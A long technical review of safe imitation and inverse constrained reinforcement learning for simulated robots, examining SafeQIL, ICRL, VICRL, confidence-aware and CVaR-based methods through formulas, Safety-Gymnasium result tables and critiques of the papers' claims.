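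Q = [M + (1 − φ)c] / (2 − φ)

In the example with φ = 0.5, M is 10.5 and the demonstrated value c is 6.5, so the critic's value settles at about 9.2. Even for a state with φ close to zero, the cap brings the value only about halfway from M to c. The cap's pull has a fixed strength because SafeQIL, unlike the cost-budget methods, has no multiplier that grows until the critics' values stay within the cap. A route with enough reward can therefore keep a value above it.

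The objective is to maximise a sum of Q values, but none of the four losses contains that sum. The demonstration loss comes closest, but it trains the critics to predict the reward from following the expert, which may be higher or lower than their current estimate. Papadopoulos and Vouros added it because a bias towards the demonstrations' expected reward helped in preliminary experiments. The demonstrated trajectories become likely only if their Q values are higher than those of the alternatives, so SafeQIL optimises for maximum likelihood only indirectly.

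### What the discriminator measures

The discriminator learns to give high scores to demonstrated states and low scores to states from the robot's own runs. If it could fit the two sets perfectly, its score would be

φ(s) = expert's frequency / (expert's frequency + robot's frequency)

where each frequency is the share of that set's states found at s. A state that only the expert visits scores 1, and one that only the robot visits scores 0. A state that both visit equally often scores 0.5.

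As the robot learns to behave like the expert, φ drifts towards 0.5 on the expert's own states, so a step there with a task reward of 2 counts as only 0.65 in the robot's runs. The demonstration loss partly corrects this because it trains the same Q values on the full task reward.

The score also can't distinguish danger from novelty. Once the robot has visited a safe state that the expert never visited, that state's ideal score is zero, the same as a deadly state's. The discriminator's imprecision keeps SafeQIL from rejecting every new state, since a state that resembles the demonstrations can still get an intermediate score.

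SafeQIL controls this imprecision with a gradient penalty. It picks random points between a demonstrated state and one of the robot's states, measures how steeply φ changes there, and penalises the squared difference between that slope and 1. At a slope of 1, the score falls from 1 to 0 over one unit of distance. The penalty therefore discourages an abrupt boundary around the demonstrations, though the meaning of "abrupt" depends on the state's units.

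The weight of this penalty is the closest thing SafeQIL has to a setting for caution. Papadopoulos and Vouros call it the most critical setting and the only one they tuned for each task, using 0.01 for one navigation task and 0.001 for an object-pushing task. They tuned it to improve the trade-off between reward and cost, which requires measuring the cost that the learner isn't supposed to see. Someone with only safe demonstrations would have to choose the value another way. The weight is also hard to interpret because it doesn't correspond to an acceptable rate of violations or a level of confidence.

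SafeQIL has an advantage over methods that forget about dangers once the robot avoids them. Its memory holds a million steps, the full length of training, so states the robot visited early on remain available as bad examples until the end.

### The nearest demonstration

The objective uses one cap for every undemonstrated state, the lowest Q value anywhere in the demonstrations. That cap would be very strict, since the last step of a successful run may be worth little. The algorithm instead finds the demonstrated state closest to the robot's state and uses the estimated value of the expert's step there as the cap c. A state near the valuable start of a demonstration therefore gets a higher cap than one near the end.

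This local cap is more sensible than the global one, but it isn't the theorem's bound. The state that looks most similar may not be where the robot would rejoin the demonstrations. A robot heading back towards a valuable state may get too low a cap because its current state resembles the end of a run. If its current state resembles a valuable state that it can't reach, the cap will be too high.

Closeness here means cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. As printed, the formula selects the demonstrated state with the *lowest* cosine similarity. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe the step as finding the closest state, so the formula is probably a misprint for the highest similarity or the lowest cosine distance. The same formula appears in the conference proceedings. A reader who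 implemented it literally would base each cap on the wrong part of the demonstrations.

Even with the formula corrected, cosine similarity ignores the size of the state vectors. A car 1 metre from a wall moving at 1 metre per second has the state (1, 1), and a car 10 metres away moving at 10 metres per second has the state (10, 10). Their similarity is 1, so they count as the same situation. Papadopoulos and Vouros list the simple retrieval method among SafeQIL's limitations and note that it can make the learner too cautious or too bold where demonstrations are sparse. They hope to replace it with a learned measure of similarity that reflects the task.

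### Back to the four routes

We can compare SafeQIL with the product of scores by treating each of the four routes as a single state where the robot collects the route's whole reward. We assume the expert's route has φ = 1. The table gives the score the shortcut needs to look better than the expert's route.

| Rewards | Product of scores (β = 1) | SafeQIL's mixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| As given (4 and 3) | 0.37 | 0.77 |
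| Doubled | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Ten times larger | 0.00005 | 0.75 |

The step-level rule requires much more evidence of safety and is far less sensitive to the scale of the reward, because SafeQIL multiplies the reward itself by φ. A shortcut worth 4 must have a φ score above 3/4 to beat a fully trusted route worth 3, and multiplying both rewards by the same factor doesn't change that threshold.

The margin narrows if the robot has learned to imitate the expert and φ on the expert's route has drifted to 0.5. That route's mixed reward is then 1.15, and the shortcut's mixed reward exceeds that at a score of only 0.42. If the demonstration loss counts equally and pulls the value back halfway towards 3, the threshold rises to 0.58.

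If the expert's route is closed and the other three routes all have φ = 0.5, their mixed rewards are 1.65 for the shortcut, 0.65 for the spare route and 0.15 for the slow one, so the robot takes the shortcut. If they all have φ = 0.05, all three mixed rewards are negative, and the robot stands still if it can do so for zero reward. No value of φ shared by all three routes makes it choose the safe spare route. The formula doesn't use the reasoning behind constraint inference, so the shortcut's higher reward counts only in its favour.

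Some of that reasoning may still hold in practice. A reward-seeking robot tends to try the shortcut early, which gives the discriminator examples of the shortcut as undemonstrated behaviour, and it rarely visits the spare route. If the shortcut's score drops below 0.34 and the spare route's stays at 0.5, the robot will choose the spare route when the expert's route is closed. But this depends on how the robot explores and how the network generalises, and the losses don't ensure it.

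### Penalising states or actions

Like conservative Q-learning, a 2020 method for training a policy on recorded data, SafeQIL lowers Q values where the data give little support. The difference, according to Papadopoulos and Vouros, is that conservative Q-learning lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, while SafeQIL lowers the value of every action in an unfamiliar state.

In its most common form, conservative Q-learning adds a penalty of V(s) − Q(s, a) for each recorded step. This is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded action, so the method keeps the term that SafeQIL's objective drops. In the state with Q values of 3 and 4, the penalty is 1.31, and the learner can reduce it only by raising the recorded action's Q value relative to the other action's.

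Suppose a robot car on a mountain road is in a position where the expert drove straight on. Conservative Q-learning lowers the value of swerving towards the edge because the expert didn't swerve there. In SafeQIL, swerving keeps most of its task reward because the car's current state is familiar. Its value falls only when the critics learn that it leads to unfamiliar states. If a rule forbids an action that doesn't lead to unfamiliar states, such as sounding the horn, SafeQIL applies almost no penalty for breaking it.

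Judging states is more useful after the car has left the road, because the recorded data contain no action for conservative Q-learning to favour there, but SafeQIL can learn which actions lead back. It learns this from the robot's own experience, so during training the robot has to enter unfamiliar states, some of which may be dangerous.

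## Which methods kept both safety and reward when tested on the same tasks?

No method kept both safety and reward on all four simulated tasks when Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SafeQIL with earlier methods in 2026. All the methods learned from the same human demonstrations. VICRL, which learns a distribution of safety scores, did very well on the task with the simplest constraint. On the two hardest tasks, the methods often violated the safety constraints, earned almost no reward, or both.

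### Four tasks and forty demonstrations

The tasks come from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of simulated robot tasks. Each task's name gives the robot (Point or Car), the job and the difficulty level.

- In PointGoal1, the robot drives to a goal, which jumps to a new random place whenever the robot reaches it. Entering any of eight hazard areas adds cost, as Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page explains.
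- In PointCircle2, the robot earns reward by circling quickly, and going outside four boundary walls adds cost. Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle* page gives the reward for a step as the robot's speed around the centre divided by one plus its distance from the circle.
- In CarButton1, the car must touch whichever of four buttons is lit. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Button* page, it incurs cost by pressing a wrong button, touching one of four moving objects called gremlins or entering one of four hazard areas.
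- In CarPush2, the car pushes a box to a goal. Safety-Gymnasium's *Push* page lists four hazard areas and four pillars that add cost.

In every task except PointCircle2, the robot earns reward for getting closer to its target, loses the same amount for moving away, and gets a bonus for finishing the task. In CarPush2, bringing the box closer to the goal also counts. A robot that never moves earns about zero, and a negative total means it drove away from its target.

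A person steered the robots by keyboard to produce 40 demonstrations of each task, all with zero cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros trained every method with three random seeds, then ran 40 evaluation episodes.

SafeQIL was compared with ICRL (the single-score method), VICRL and SAC-GAIL. SAC-GAIL trains soft actor-critic (SAC) on a discriminator's score alone, with no task reward, so it tests whether pure imitation is enough. The comparison also includes two standard algorithms that maximise reward and ignore safety: SAC, on which SafeQIL is built, and PPO, on which ICRL and VICRL are built. ICRL had two settings, one with 500,000 training steps and one with 3 million. VICRL trained for 3 million steps, and SafeQIL and SAC-GAIL for 1 million each.

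### Rewards and costs

Each entry gives the average reward, followed by the average cost.

| Method | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.4; 0 | 24.3; 0 | 14.1; 0 | 7.5; 0 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3; 34.2 | 27.1; 29.3 | −3.8; 70.1 | −0.6; 57.2 |
| ICRL, short training | 23.2; 62.6 | 28.4; 177.9 | 0.3; 222.0 | 0.0; 203.1 |
| ICRL, long training | −0.5; 42.8 | 8.2; 34.1 | −15.8; 145.9 | 1.2; 178.8 |
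| VICRL | 21.9; 63.0 | 26.3; 5.5 | −14.1; 34.7 | −9.1; 55.8 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.2; 44.8 | 11.9; 34.0 | 0.1; 98.2 | 0.8; 88.0 |
| SAC, no constraint | 27.5; 49.2 | 58.8; 392.2 | 19.5; 299.3 | 1.5; 245.4 |
| PPO, short training | 23.6; 61.0 | 43.2; 250.4 | 11.7; 460.5 | 0.4; 316.5 |
| PPO, long training | 26.7; 57.2 | 32.6; 408.7 | 11.7; 431.8 | 0.7; 238.6 |

On PointGoal1, SafeQIL's cost was 30% lower than SAC's (34.2 versus 49.2), but its reward was 81% lower (5.3 versus 27.5). The human demonstrations it learned from earned a higher reward, 11.4, at zero cost. VICRL and the short ICRL training kept roughly four-fifths of SAC's reward but had a higher cost than SAC, even though SAC ignores safety.

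An agent can earn most of the available reward on this task safely. OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, publishes results for learners that do observe the cost. On OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* page, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit of 25 earned a reward of 21.5 at a cost of 19.2, after three times as much training as SafeQIL. The *Model-based Algorithms* page reports a reward of 22.9 at a cost of 0.04 on a variant of the task for SafeLOOP, a method that plans ahead with a learned model. The human earned only about half of the available reward, which is a problem for constraint inference because it relies on an expert close to the best safe policy.

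SafeQIL's formula may explain why it lost so much reward. Its penalty for an unfamiliar state, ln φ, has a fixed scale, while the rewards in these tasks are tiny. SAC's reward of 27.5 on PointGoal1 averages about 0.027 per step, and at that level the mixed reward is positive only if φ is above about 0.86. Yet φ tends to drift towards 0.5 even on the expert's own states. On PointCircle2, where SAC earns about 0.12 per step, the break-even φ is about 0.73, and SafeQIL kept 46% of SAC's reward. The break-even values for CarButton1 and CarPush2 are about 0.88 and 0.96, and SafeQIL's reward was negative on both. This calculation is only a rough guide, because it spreads the reward evenly over the steps and leaves out the demonstration loss, but it correctly ranks the four tasks by the share of SAC's reward that SafeQIL lost.

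The best results were on PointCircle2, where VICRL earned slightly more reward than the human with a safety cost of 5.5, and SafeQIL earned about the same with a safety cost of 29.3. The walls in PointCircle2 stay in the same place in every run. The other tasks place their objects at random, so the learner has to recognise hazards from its sensor readings. VICRL's earlier successes were also on constraints with one fixed threshold.

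On CarButton1, VICRL had the lowest cost of any learner, 34.7, but its reward was −14.1. If a unit of distance is worth one point, the car ended up about 14 units farther from its target than it started. The objects start within a square three units wide, so the cost would then be low mostly because the car drove away from anything it could hit.

However, CarButton1 is hard even for learners trained with the cost signal. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* page covers 16 safe learners, each trained for 10 million steps. Fourteen earned rewards between −2.1 and 1.5, and the best earned 4.5 at a cost of 25. The failures on this task are therefore weak evidence against learning from demonstrations, although a safe solution does exist, since the human earned 14.1 at zero cost.

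On CarPush2, even SAC earned a reward of only 1.5, a fifth of the human's, so no method produced a robot that pushed boxes well. SAC-GAIL earned 0.8 with a cost of 88.0, and SafeQIL earned a slightly negative reward with a cost of 57.2.

SAC-GAIL also earned more reward than SafeQIL on PointGoal1 and CarButton1, even though it never received the task reward. SafeQIL had a lower average cost than SAC-GAIL on all four tasks, so the reward information it gets seems to have improved its safety but not its reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently reduces costs compared with ICRL and VICRL. This holds for ICRL, but VICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, though only by 1.4 on CarPush2.

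### The trade-off ratio

To choose a winner for each task, Papadopoulos and Vouros divide the percentage fall in cost by the percentage fall in reward, both measured against SAC:

ρ = cost reduction (%) / reward reduction (%)

For SafeQIL on PointGoal1 this is 30.4 / 80.8 = 0.38. A higher ratio means more safety for each percent of reward given up. The last two rows below apply the same formula to the human and to a robot that never moves, assuming that such a robot earns nothing and incurs no cost. (In CarButton1 a gremlin might still run into it.)

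| Method | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 0.38 | 1.71 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| ICRL, short training | Cost rose | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| ICRL, long training | 0.13 | 1.06 | 0.28 | 1.16 |
| VICRL | Cost rose | 1.78 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.12 | 1.14 | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| Human | 1.71 | 1.70 | 3.62 | −0.25 |
| Robot that never moves | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

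The motionless robot beats every learner on PointGoal1 and CarButton1. Running SAC in some episodes and leaving the robot parked in the rest would also give a ratio of 1, because reward and cost would fall by the same percentage. On PointGoal1, running SAC in 19% of episodes would earn the same reward as SafeQIL (5.3) at a cost of 9.4 instead of 34.2. A useful safety method should do better than this baseline. On PointCircle2 all five methods did, VICRL and SafeQIL by a wide margin.

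The ratio is also misleading for very good behaviour. On CarPush2, the human earned more reward than SAC at zero cost, but the human's ratio is −0.25 because the fall in reward from SAC is negative. On PointCircle2, the human scores slightly below SafeQIL, which earned 2.8 more reward but incurred a cost of 29.3.

Reward losses can exceed 100% because a robot's reward can fall below zero. VICRL lost 10.6 points of reward on CarPush2 and 33.6 on CarButton1. The smaller loss is the larger percentage, 703% compared with 172%, because SAC's reward on CarPush2 was only 1.5.

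The choice of SAC as the baseline also affects the comparison. ICRL builds on PPO, so comparing it with SAC mixes the effect of the learned constraint with the difference between PPO and SAC. On CarButton1, ICRL's cost after the short training was 26% lower than SAC's but 52% lower than PPO's in the same setting. SAC's cost varies between training setups, too. In OmniSafe's longer training on PointGoal1, unconstrained SAC had a cost of 67.6, and VICRL's 63.0 would be an improvement on that figure.

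A second version of the ratio adds one standard deviation to each average cost and subtracts one from each average reward, to penalise methods whose results vary between training runs. On CarButton1, SAC-GAIL leads SafeQIL by 0.68 to 0.64 on the averages, but SafeQIL leads by 0.39 to 0.34 after the adjustment. SafeQIL's cost on this task averaged 70 with a standard deviation of 73, giving an adjusted cost of 143. Because costs are never negative, at least one of the three training runs must have had an average cost above 143, so the adjusted cost isn't the worst-case bound that Papadopoulos and Vouros take it to be.

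### Settings chosen with the hidden cost

Papadopoulos and Vouros used the hidden cost to choose settings for SafeQIL's gradient penalty and for the methods they compared it with. They tried six weights for the penalty, from 0.0001 to 0.05. They also tried all three published ICRL configurations and all nine published VICRL configurations on PointGoal1. They then chose the weight δ, which discourages large constraints, from eight values between 0.1 and 0.8.

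The best value of δ differed widely between tasks. The short ICRL training used δ = 0.7 on PointGoal1 and 0.8 on CarPush2, but 0.1 on the other two tasks. A user with only safe demonstrations wouldn't know whether to choose a high or low value.

This probably makes the results better than a user would get in the situation the methods are meant for, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, since all the methods had the same kind of help.

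### Removing parts of SafeQIL

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on PointGoal1 with one part removed or changed at a time. In the table, the number after ± is the standard deviation over the three training runs, and the ratio comes from applying their formula to the averages.

| Version | Reward | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeQIL | 5.3 | 34.2 ± 2.7 | 0.38 |
| Without the task loss | 2.7 | 15.4 ± 13.8 | 0.76 |
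| Without the safety loss | 1.1 | 45.0 ± 5.0 | 0.09 |
| Without the cap loss | 4.3 | 29.0 ± 14.0 | 0.49 |
| Without the demonstration loss | −3.7 | 8.4 ± 3.8 | 0.73 |
| Values forced to equal the cap | −10.6 | 15.5 ± 8.7 | 0.49 |
| Cap not matched to similar states | 3.7 | 30.3 ± 19.1 | 0.45 |

Removing the safety loss, which applies the penalty for unfamiliar states, raised the cost to 45.0, the highest in the table, and lowered the reward.

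With the demonstration loss, SafeQIL's robot takes more risks to reach its goals. Without it, the cost dropped to 8.4 but the reward fell to −3.7, so the robot avoided unsafe behaviour by staying away from its goals. Part of this change may be due to the gradient penalty, which was also ten times weaker in the version without the demonstration loss than in the full method.

The evidence for the cap is weaker. Removing it lowered the average cost from 34.2 to 29.0 but raised the standard deviation from 2.7 to 14.0. Papadopoulos and Vouros take the larger standard deviation as a sign that the cap makes training more consistent, but three runs are very few for estimating a spread. If the costs are normally distributed, chance alone would produce a gap this large between two standard deviations about 7% of the time. The average costs are also too close, given the spread, to show whether the cap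 makes the robot safer or less safe.

The SafeQIL paper also describes the full method as having the most effective balance of reward and cost, but five of the six altered versions did better on the paper's own ratio. After the adjustment for variation, the versions without the demonstration loss and without the task loss still lead, with 0.65 and 0.45 against 0.32 for the full method. However, one of these two versions has a negative reward and the other earns half as much as full SafeQIL, so their higher ratios don't make them better robots. The full method's reward is the highest in the table, which is a better argument for it than the ratio.

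### More demonstrations, worse results?

Papadopoulos and Vouros also trained the methods on 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations of PointGoal1 and CarPush2, and report that the results generally got worse. This is surprising because more demonstrations should show the learner more safe behaviour and so reduce both errors.

This is fairly clear for SafeQIL on CarPush2, where its cost was 57.2 with 40 demonstrations, 58.1 with 80, 100.1 with 160 and 77.3 with 320, and its reward was lowest with 80. The PointGoal1 results are more complicated. With 160 demonstrations, SafeQIL earned a reward of 11.3, about as much as the human and twice as much as with 40, while its cost stayed at 34. Its cost got worse only with 320 demonstrations, when it reached 43.9. The ratio based on averages rises from 0.38 to 0.45 to 0.52 over the first three dataset sizes. The steady decline that Papadopoulos and Vouros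 describe appears only in the adjusted ratio, because the training runs differed more from one another.

They suggest that the human's strategy drifted. The person recorded the demonstrations over several days and may have steered past the same arrangement of obstacles in different ways, which would give the learner conflicting actions for similar states. In SafeQIL, two similar states could then have very different caps, depending on which demonstration was nearest.

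The human demonstrator's scores improved with practice. Each larger dataset contains the smaller one, so we can calculate the average reward of the newly added demonstrations. On CarPush2, it rose from 7.5 for the first 40 demonstrations to 9.3 for the last 160, and on PointGoal1 it rose from 11.4 to 13.1. These averages don't show whether the improvement harmed the learners.

One difficulty is that the settings changed along with the datasets. VICRL shows the problem best:

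| Demonstrations | PointGoal1: δ | PointGoal1: cost | CarPush2: δ | CarPush2: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6 | 63.0 | 0.1 | 55.8 |
| 80 | 0.1 | 33.0 | 0.6 | 195.6 |
| 160 | 0.7 | 62.9 | 0.4 | 145.7 |
| 320 | 0.2 | 54.8 | 0.2 | 97.1 |

The cost follows δ closely but has no consistent relation to the number of demonstrations. On CarPush2, it rises with every increase in δ, from 55.8 at 0.1 to 195.6 at 0.6. On PointGoal1, it rises and then levels off at about 63. We would expect this, since a larger δ discourages the learner from forbidding things. Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute VICRL's swings between dataset sizes to conflicting demonstrations, but the swings therefore look more like an effect of tuning.

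Results are mixed when a method's setting is held fixed across dataset sizes. The short ICRL training's cost on PointGoal1 hardly changed with δ = 0.7, at 62.6, 66.2 and 60.4 for 40, 80 and 160 demonstrations. SAC-GAIL's cost on CarPush2 went from 91.0 to 148.2 and then 125.0 across the three larger datasets, which used the same gradient penalty. SafeQIL's cost on CarPush2 rose by 20 between 40 and 320 demonstrations with the same penalty, but the standard deviations were 30 and 44. Some of the decline may well be real, but three training runs per dataset are too few to measure it.

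Drift also can't fully explain SafeQIL's case. Its discriminator takes only states as input, so it shouldn't become less accurate when a person acts differently in the same state, and a person who takes a new safe path should increase the number of states it classes as familiar. Another possible cause is the size of the networks, which have only two hidden layers of 32 units each and may be too small to represent several driving styles at once.

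Papadopoulos and Vouros propose recurrent networks, whose memory of recent steps could help identify which style a demonstration follows. An easier first experiment would test whether drift is to blame by training on 40 demonstrations from a single session, then on 40 drawn from all the sessions, with the same settings. If it is, the model trained on the mixed set should do worse.

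## Can a user choose the balance as a confidence or risk level?

A stopping threshold or penalty weight means little outside the algorithm that uses it, and researchers often set it by looking at the hidden cost. A user would find it easier to ask for 90% confidence that the robot's rules are strict enough, or to say how much the worst outcomes should count. Several methods accept a confidence or risk level like this, but each relies on a model of the expert, and if that model is wrong, the level can be wrong too.

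### Asking for 90% confidence

Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, present a method that takes a confidence level along with the demonstrations. It returns a constraint meant to be at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. For cars on a highway, a 90% constraint would be a following distance that has a 90% chance of being no shorter than the true minimum. (The paper's own driving example states this inequality the wrong way round.)

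They interpret a trajectory's feasibility score as the share of people who would judge it safe. This share is unknown, so the learner keeps a Beta distribution over it. The user picks a confidence level, and the learner uses a deliberately low value from the distribution as the score. At 90% confidence, the true share has a 90% chance of exceeding this value. Liu and colleagues' VICRL also learns a Beta distribution, but doesn't let the user pick a confidence level.

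A neural network builds the distribution by comparing the trajectory with every demonstration. Each comparison can add up to one unit of evidence that the trajectory is safe, and up to one unit that it isn't. If n units favour safety and none count against it, the score at confidence c is

(1 − c)^(1/(n + 1))

| Evidence of safety (n) | Score at 50% confidence | Score at 70% | Score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
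| 2 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 29 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

A higher confidence level lowers the score and makes the robot more cautious. More demonstrations raise the score, which loosens the constraint.

The network can cancel a stricter confidence setting because it also sets how much evidence each comparison provides. It learns these amounts by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, which depends only on the score. Two units of evidence at 50% confidence and nine units at 90% both give a score of 0.79, so the network can offset the higher confidence level by increasing the evidence. The training objective has no prior to discourage this. The number of demonstrations limits the evidence, but with 150 demonstrations the score at 90% confidence can still reach 0.985.

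The setting had the intended effect in tests. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tried confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on Walker with 150 demonstrations, and both violations and reward fell as confidence rose. In tests on five simulated robots at 70% confidence, the share of runs that broke the constraint fell below 30% on every task except the pendulum.

These tests measure how often the robot breaks the true constraint, not the chance that the learned constraint is strict enough. Suppose 50 robots learn the four routes at 90% confidence, and five of them learn a constraint that leaves the shortcut open. Those five break the rule every time by taking the shortcut, and the other 45 never do. The average violation rate is 10%, as the user might expect, but no single robot breaks the rule 10% of the time. The same average could also come from 50 constraints that are all slightly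 too loose.

The method can also help a user decide whether to collect more demonstrations. The user sets a reward the policy must reach, and if the policy falls short at the chosen confidence, the learner may need more data. On Walker at 80% confidence, raising the target from 1,000 to 2,000 increased the number of demonstrations needed. More data won't help if the target is higher than any safe policy can reach. On the four routes, for example, the best safe route is worth 3, so no number of demonstrations will be enough for a target of 3.5.

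Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an expert who never errs, and that it can't guarantee a policy free of violations.

### Counting the worst cases more heavily

A confidence level treats a scratch and a fatal crash alike, since either one breaks the constraint. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging over the worst outcomes. For a level α of 0.9, it is the average of the worst 10%. The older measure, value at risk, is the outcome at the edge of that 10%, so it ignores how bad things get beyond the edge. For a total reward X, a formula that also works when there are only a few possible outcomes is

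CVaR = the maximum over σ of [σ − average of max(σ − X, 0) / (1 − α)]

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply this to a learner that is unsure of the reward. The learner keeps many possible rewards, each with a probability, and chooses the policy that maximises

m × average reward + (1 − m) × CVaR

The user sets m between 0, for full caution, and 1, for the average alone.

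To apply this to the four routes, let the reward include harm. Suppose the learner assigns a 95% probability to the shortcut being safe, with a reward of 4, and a 5% probability to it being dangerous, in which case a penalty of 10 lowers the reward to −6. It treats the reward of the expert's route as certain.

| | Average | Value at risk (α = 0.9) | CVaR (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 3.5 | 4 | −1 |
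| Expert's route | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Half of the worst 10% of the shortcut's outcomes are dangerous and half are safe, so their average reward is (−6 + 4)/2 = −1. Value at risk does not reflect the danger, because the danger's probability is below 10%. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, its average reward is 3 + 0.5p and its CVaR is 3 − 4p, so the trade-off curve is a straight line. Each point gained in average reward lowers CVaR by eight points. The robot takes the shortcut only if m is above 0.89.

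For a danger rarer than 10%, using CVaR at α = 0.9 is the same as multiplying the penalty by 10. A robot that considers only the average avoids the shortcut if the chance of danger is above 10%, while a fully cautious one avoids it above 1%. So the risk level depends on the learner's estimate of the penalty being sensible. Nor can the risk level correct a poor belief about which routes are suspicious. If the expert's route is closed and the learner gives the shortcut and the spare route the same 5% chance of danger, the shortcut is better on both the average and CVaR, and the robot takes it at every value of m.

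### The case against both extremes

Brown and colleagues argue that planning for the average reward is too optimistic when mistakes have serious consequences, because a good average can hide a small chance of disaster. An adversarial planner, which plans for the worst conceivable reward, is too cautious because it gives a one-in-a-million danger the same weight as a likely one. It may avoid red flooring because it could be lava, or never merge onto a busy highway.

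They tested the trade-off between average reward and CVaR on a factory problem in which replacing a machine part is expensive and leaving it alone usually costs little but occasionally a lot. The best policy with m = 1 never replaced a part, while the best policy with m = 0 always did so in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Along the trade-off curve between these policies, giving up a little average reward greatly improved CVaR.

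A second test used a grid of red and white cells and one demonstration that stayed on white. The average-reward policy took a shortcut through the red cells. An adversarial method avoided red, but because it also tried to match the demonstration's features exactly, it wandered instead of going straight to the exit.

Even at full caution (m = 0), the policy didn't always avoid red cells. When it maximised CVaR directly, it crossed one, because some of the rewards the learner considered penalised white cells and made a shorter path safer. When it maximised the CVaR of its advantage over the demonstrator, it avoided red completely. A user who sets m to 0 therefore also has to decide whether to measure the robot's worst case on its own or relative to the demonstrator.

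*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movement. In one task, a robot could cross a grey area that usually gave a bonus but had a 5% chance of a 500-point penalty, for an average value of +5. The robot drove straight through at high values of m and took a longer way round at low values. But the policy trained with m = 0 did worse than the one trained with m = 0.2 on both average reward and CVaR. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, because at m = 0 the robot learns only from the rewards under which it currently does badly.

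Their test with a robotic arm is closer to the problem of undemonstrated states. The learner received five pairs of demonstrations, with the better one in each pair marked, and no demonstration entered one region of the table. The possible rewards for that region ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. An arm trained on the average reward spent 13.5 steps per run there, compared with 1.7 for the risk-averse arm, and both spent about 100 steps at the target. The comparison covers only three training runs per method, and results varied widely between runs.

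The reported value of m was 0.15 for the arm, 0.3 for a boxing game and 0.8 for a robot collecting litter. For the game and the litter robot, it was the best of the values tried. A user choosing m in advance would have had little reason to pick such different values.

### Randomness and lack of data

A robot may break a constraint because the world is unpredictable or because it has learned the constraint badly. More demonstrations can help only with the second cause. Xu and Liu (2024) handle these two causes separately in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

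To account for randomness, a cost budget can limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a policy's total cost instead of its average. CVaR is the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst runs. Suppose a path along a cliff has a 2% chance of a fall that costs 1, and the budget is 0.05. The average cost is 0.02, so the path is within an ordinary budget. The average over the worst quarter of runs is 0.02/0.25 = 0.08, which exceeds the CVaR budget, so the robot can't always take the path. To calculate CVaR, the learner estimates the whole distribution of future cost from each state.

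They measure lack of data by the disagreement between the scores of several slightly different networks, which they create by randomly switching off parts of the constraint network. If every network gives a trajectory a score of 0.5, the scores agree and the trajectory is a borderline case. If half give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the scores disagree because the data don't determine which is right. The measure is the entropy of the average score minus the average entropy of the individual scores, which is 0 in the first case and 0.37 in the second.

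Training reduces this disagreement in two ways, and both could make the robot take more risks. The first rewards each network for scoring unfamiliar trajectories closer to 0.5, which represents uncertainty. In the exponential model, the shortcut was still the most likely route with a score of 0.5.

The second adds artificial trajectories to the data. A generator learns to make them resemble the demonstrations, and the learner treats them as safe. On a small grid, these examples stopped the learner from forbidding some safe cells. But nobody checks that the artificial trajectories are safe. The generator is rewarded for ending where a demonstration ended, so it could be rewarded for taking the shortcut, which ends at the same goal as the expert's route.

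Xu and Liu tested the method on three grids where each move had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random one. Their robot broke the constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of runs, compared with 33%, 19% and 45% for the best of four earlier methods on each grid. This is a clear improvement, but a robot that breaks the constraint in a third of its runs is still unsafe. When they gave a simulated runner the true constraint, CVaR usually reduced violations more than an average-cost budget did, but it sometimes made the robot too cautious to earn much reward.

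The user can choose a risk level for randomness, but the only control for uncertainty from lack of data is a weight in the training objective, which doesn't correspond to any level of confidence.

### When the reward itself varies

The same action may earn different rewards on different occasions. A robot that runs fast, for example, may usually do well but occasionally break a leg. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) try to infer both the average reward and this spread from demonstrations. A reward that is always 3 has the same average as one that is 4 in 95% of cases and −16 in the rest. A method that matches only averages can't tell them apart, although a cautious expert would avoid the second.

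The method compares the full distributions of total reward. One distribution dominates another if, for every possible total, it has at least as high a chance of exceeding that total. The learner looks for a random reward under which the expert's distribution comes as close as possible to dominating the learner's. It then trains its policy to maximise the average of the worst 5% of totals, plus an entropy bonus.

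They tested it on three simulated robots with rare penalties. The running robot, for example, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step above a speed limit. Risk-averse experts provided ten demonstrations per task. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional method | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
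| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 826 | 192 | 240 |
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

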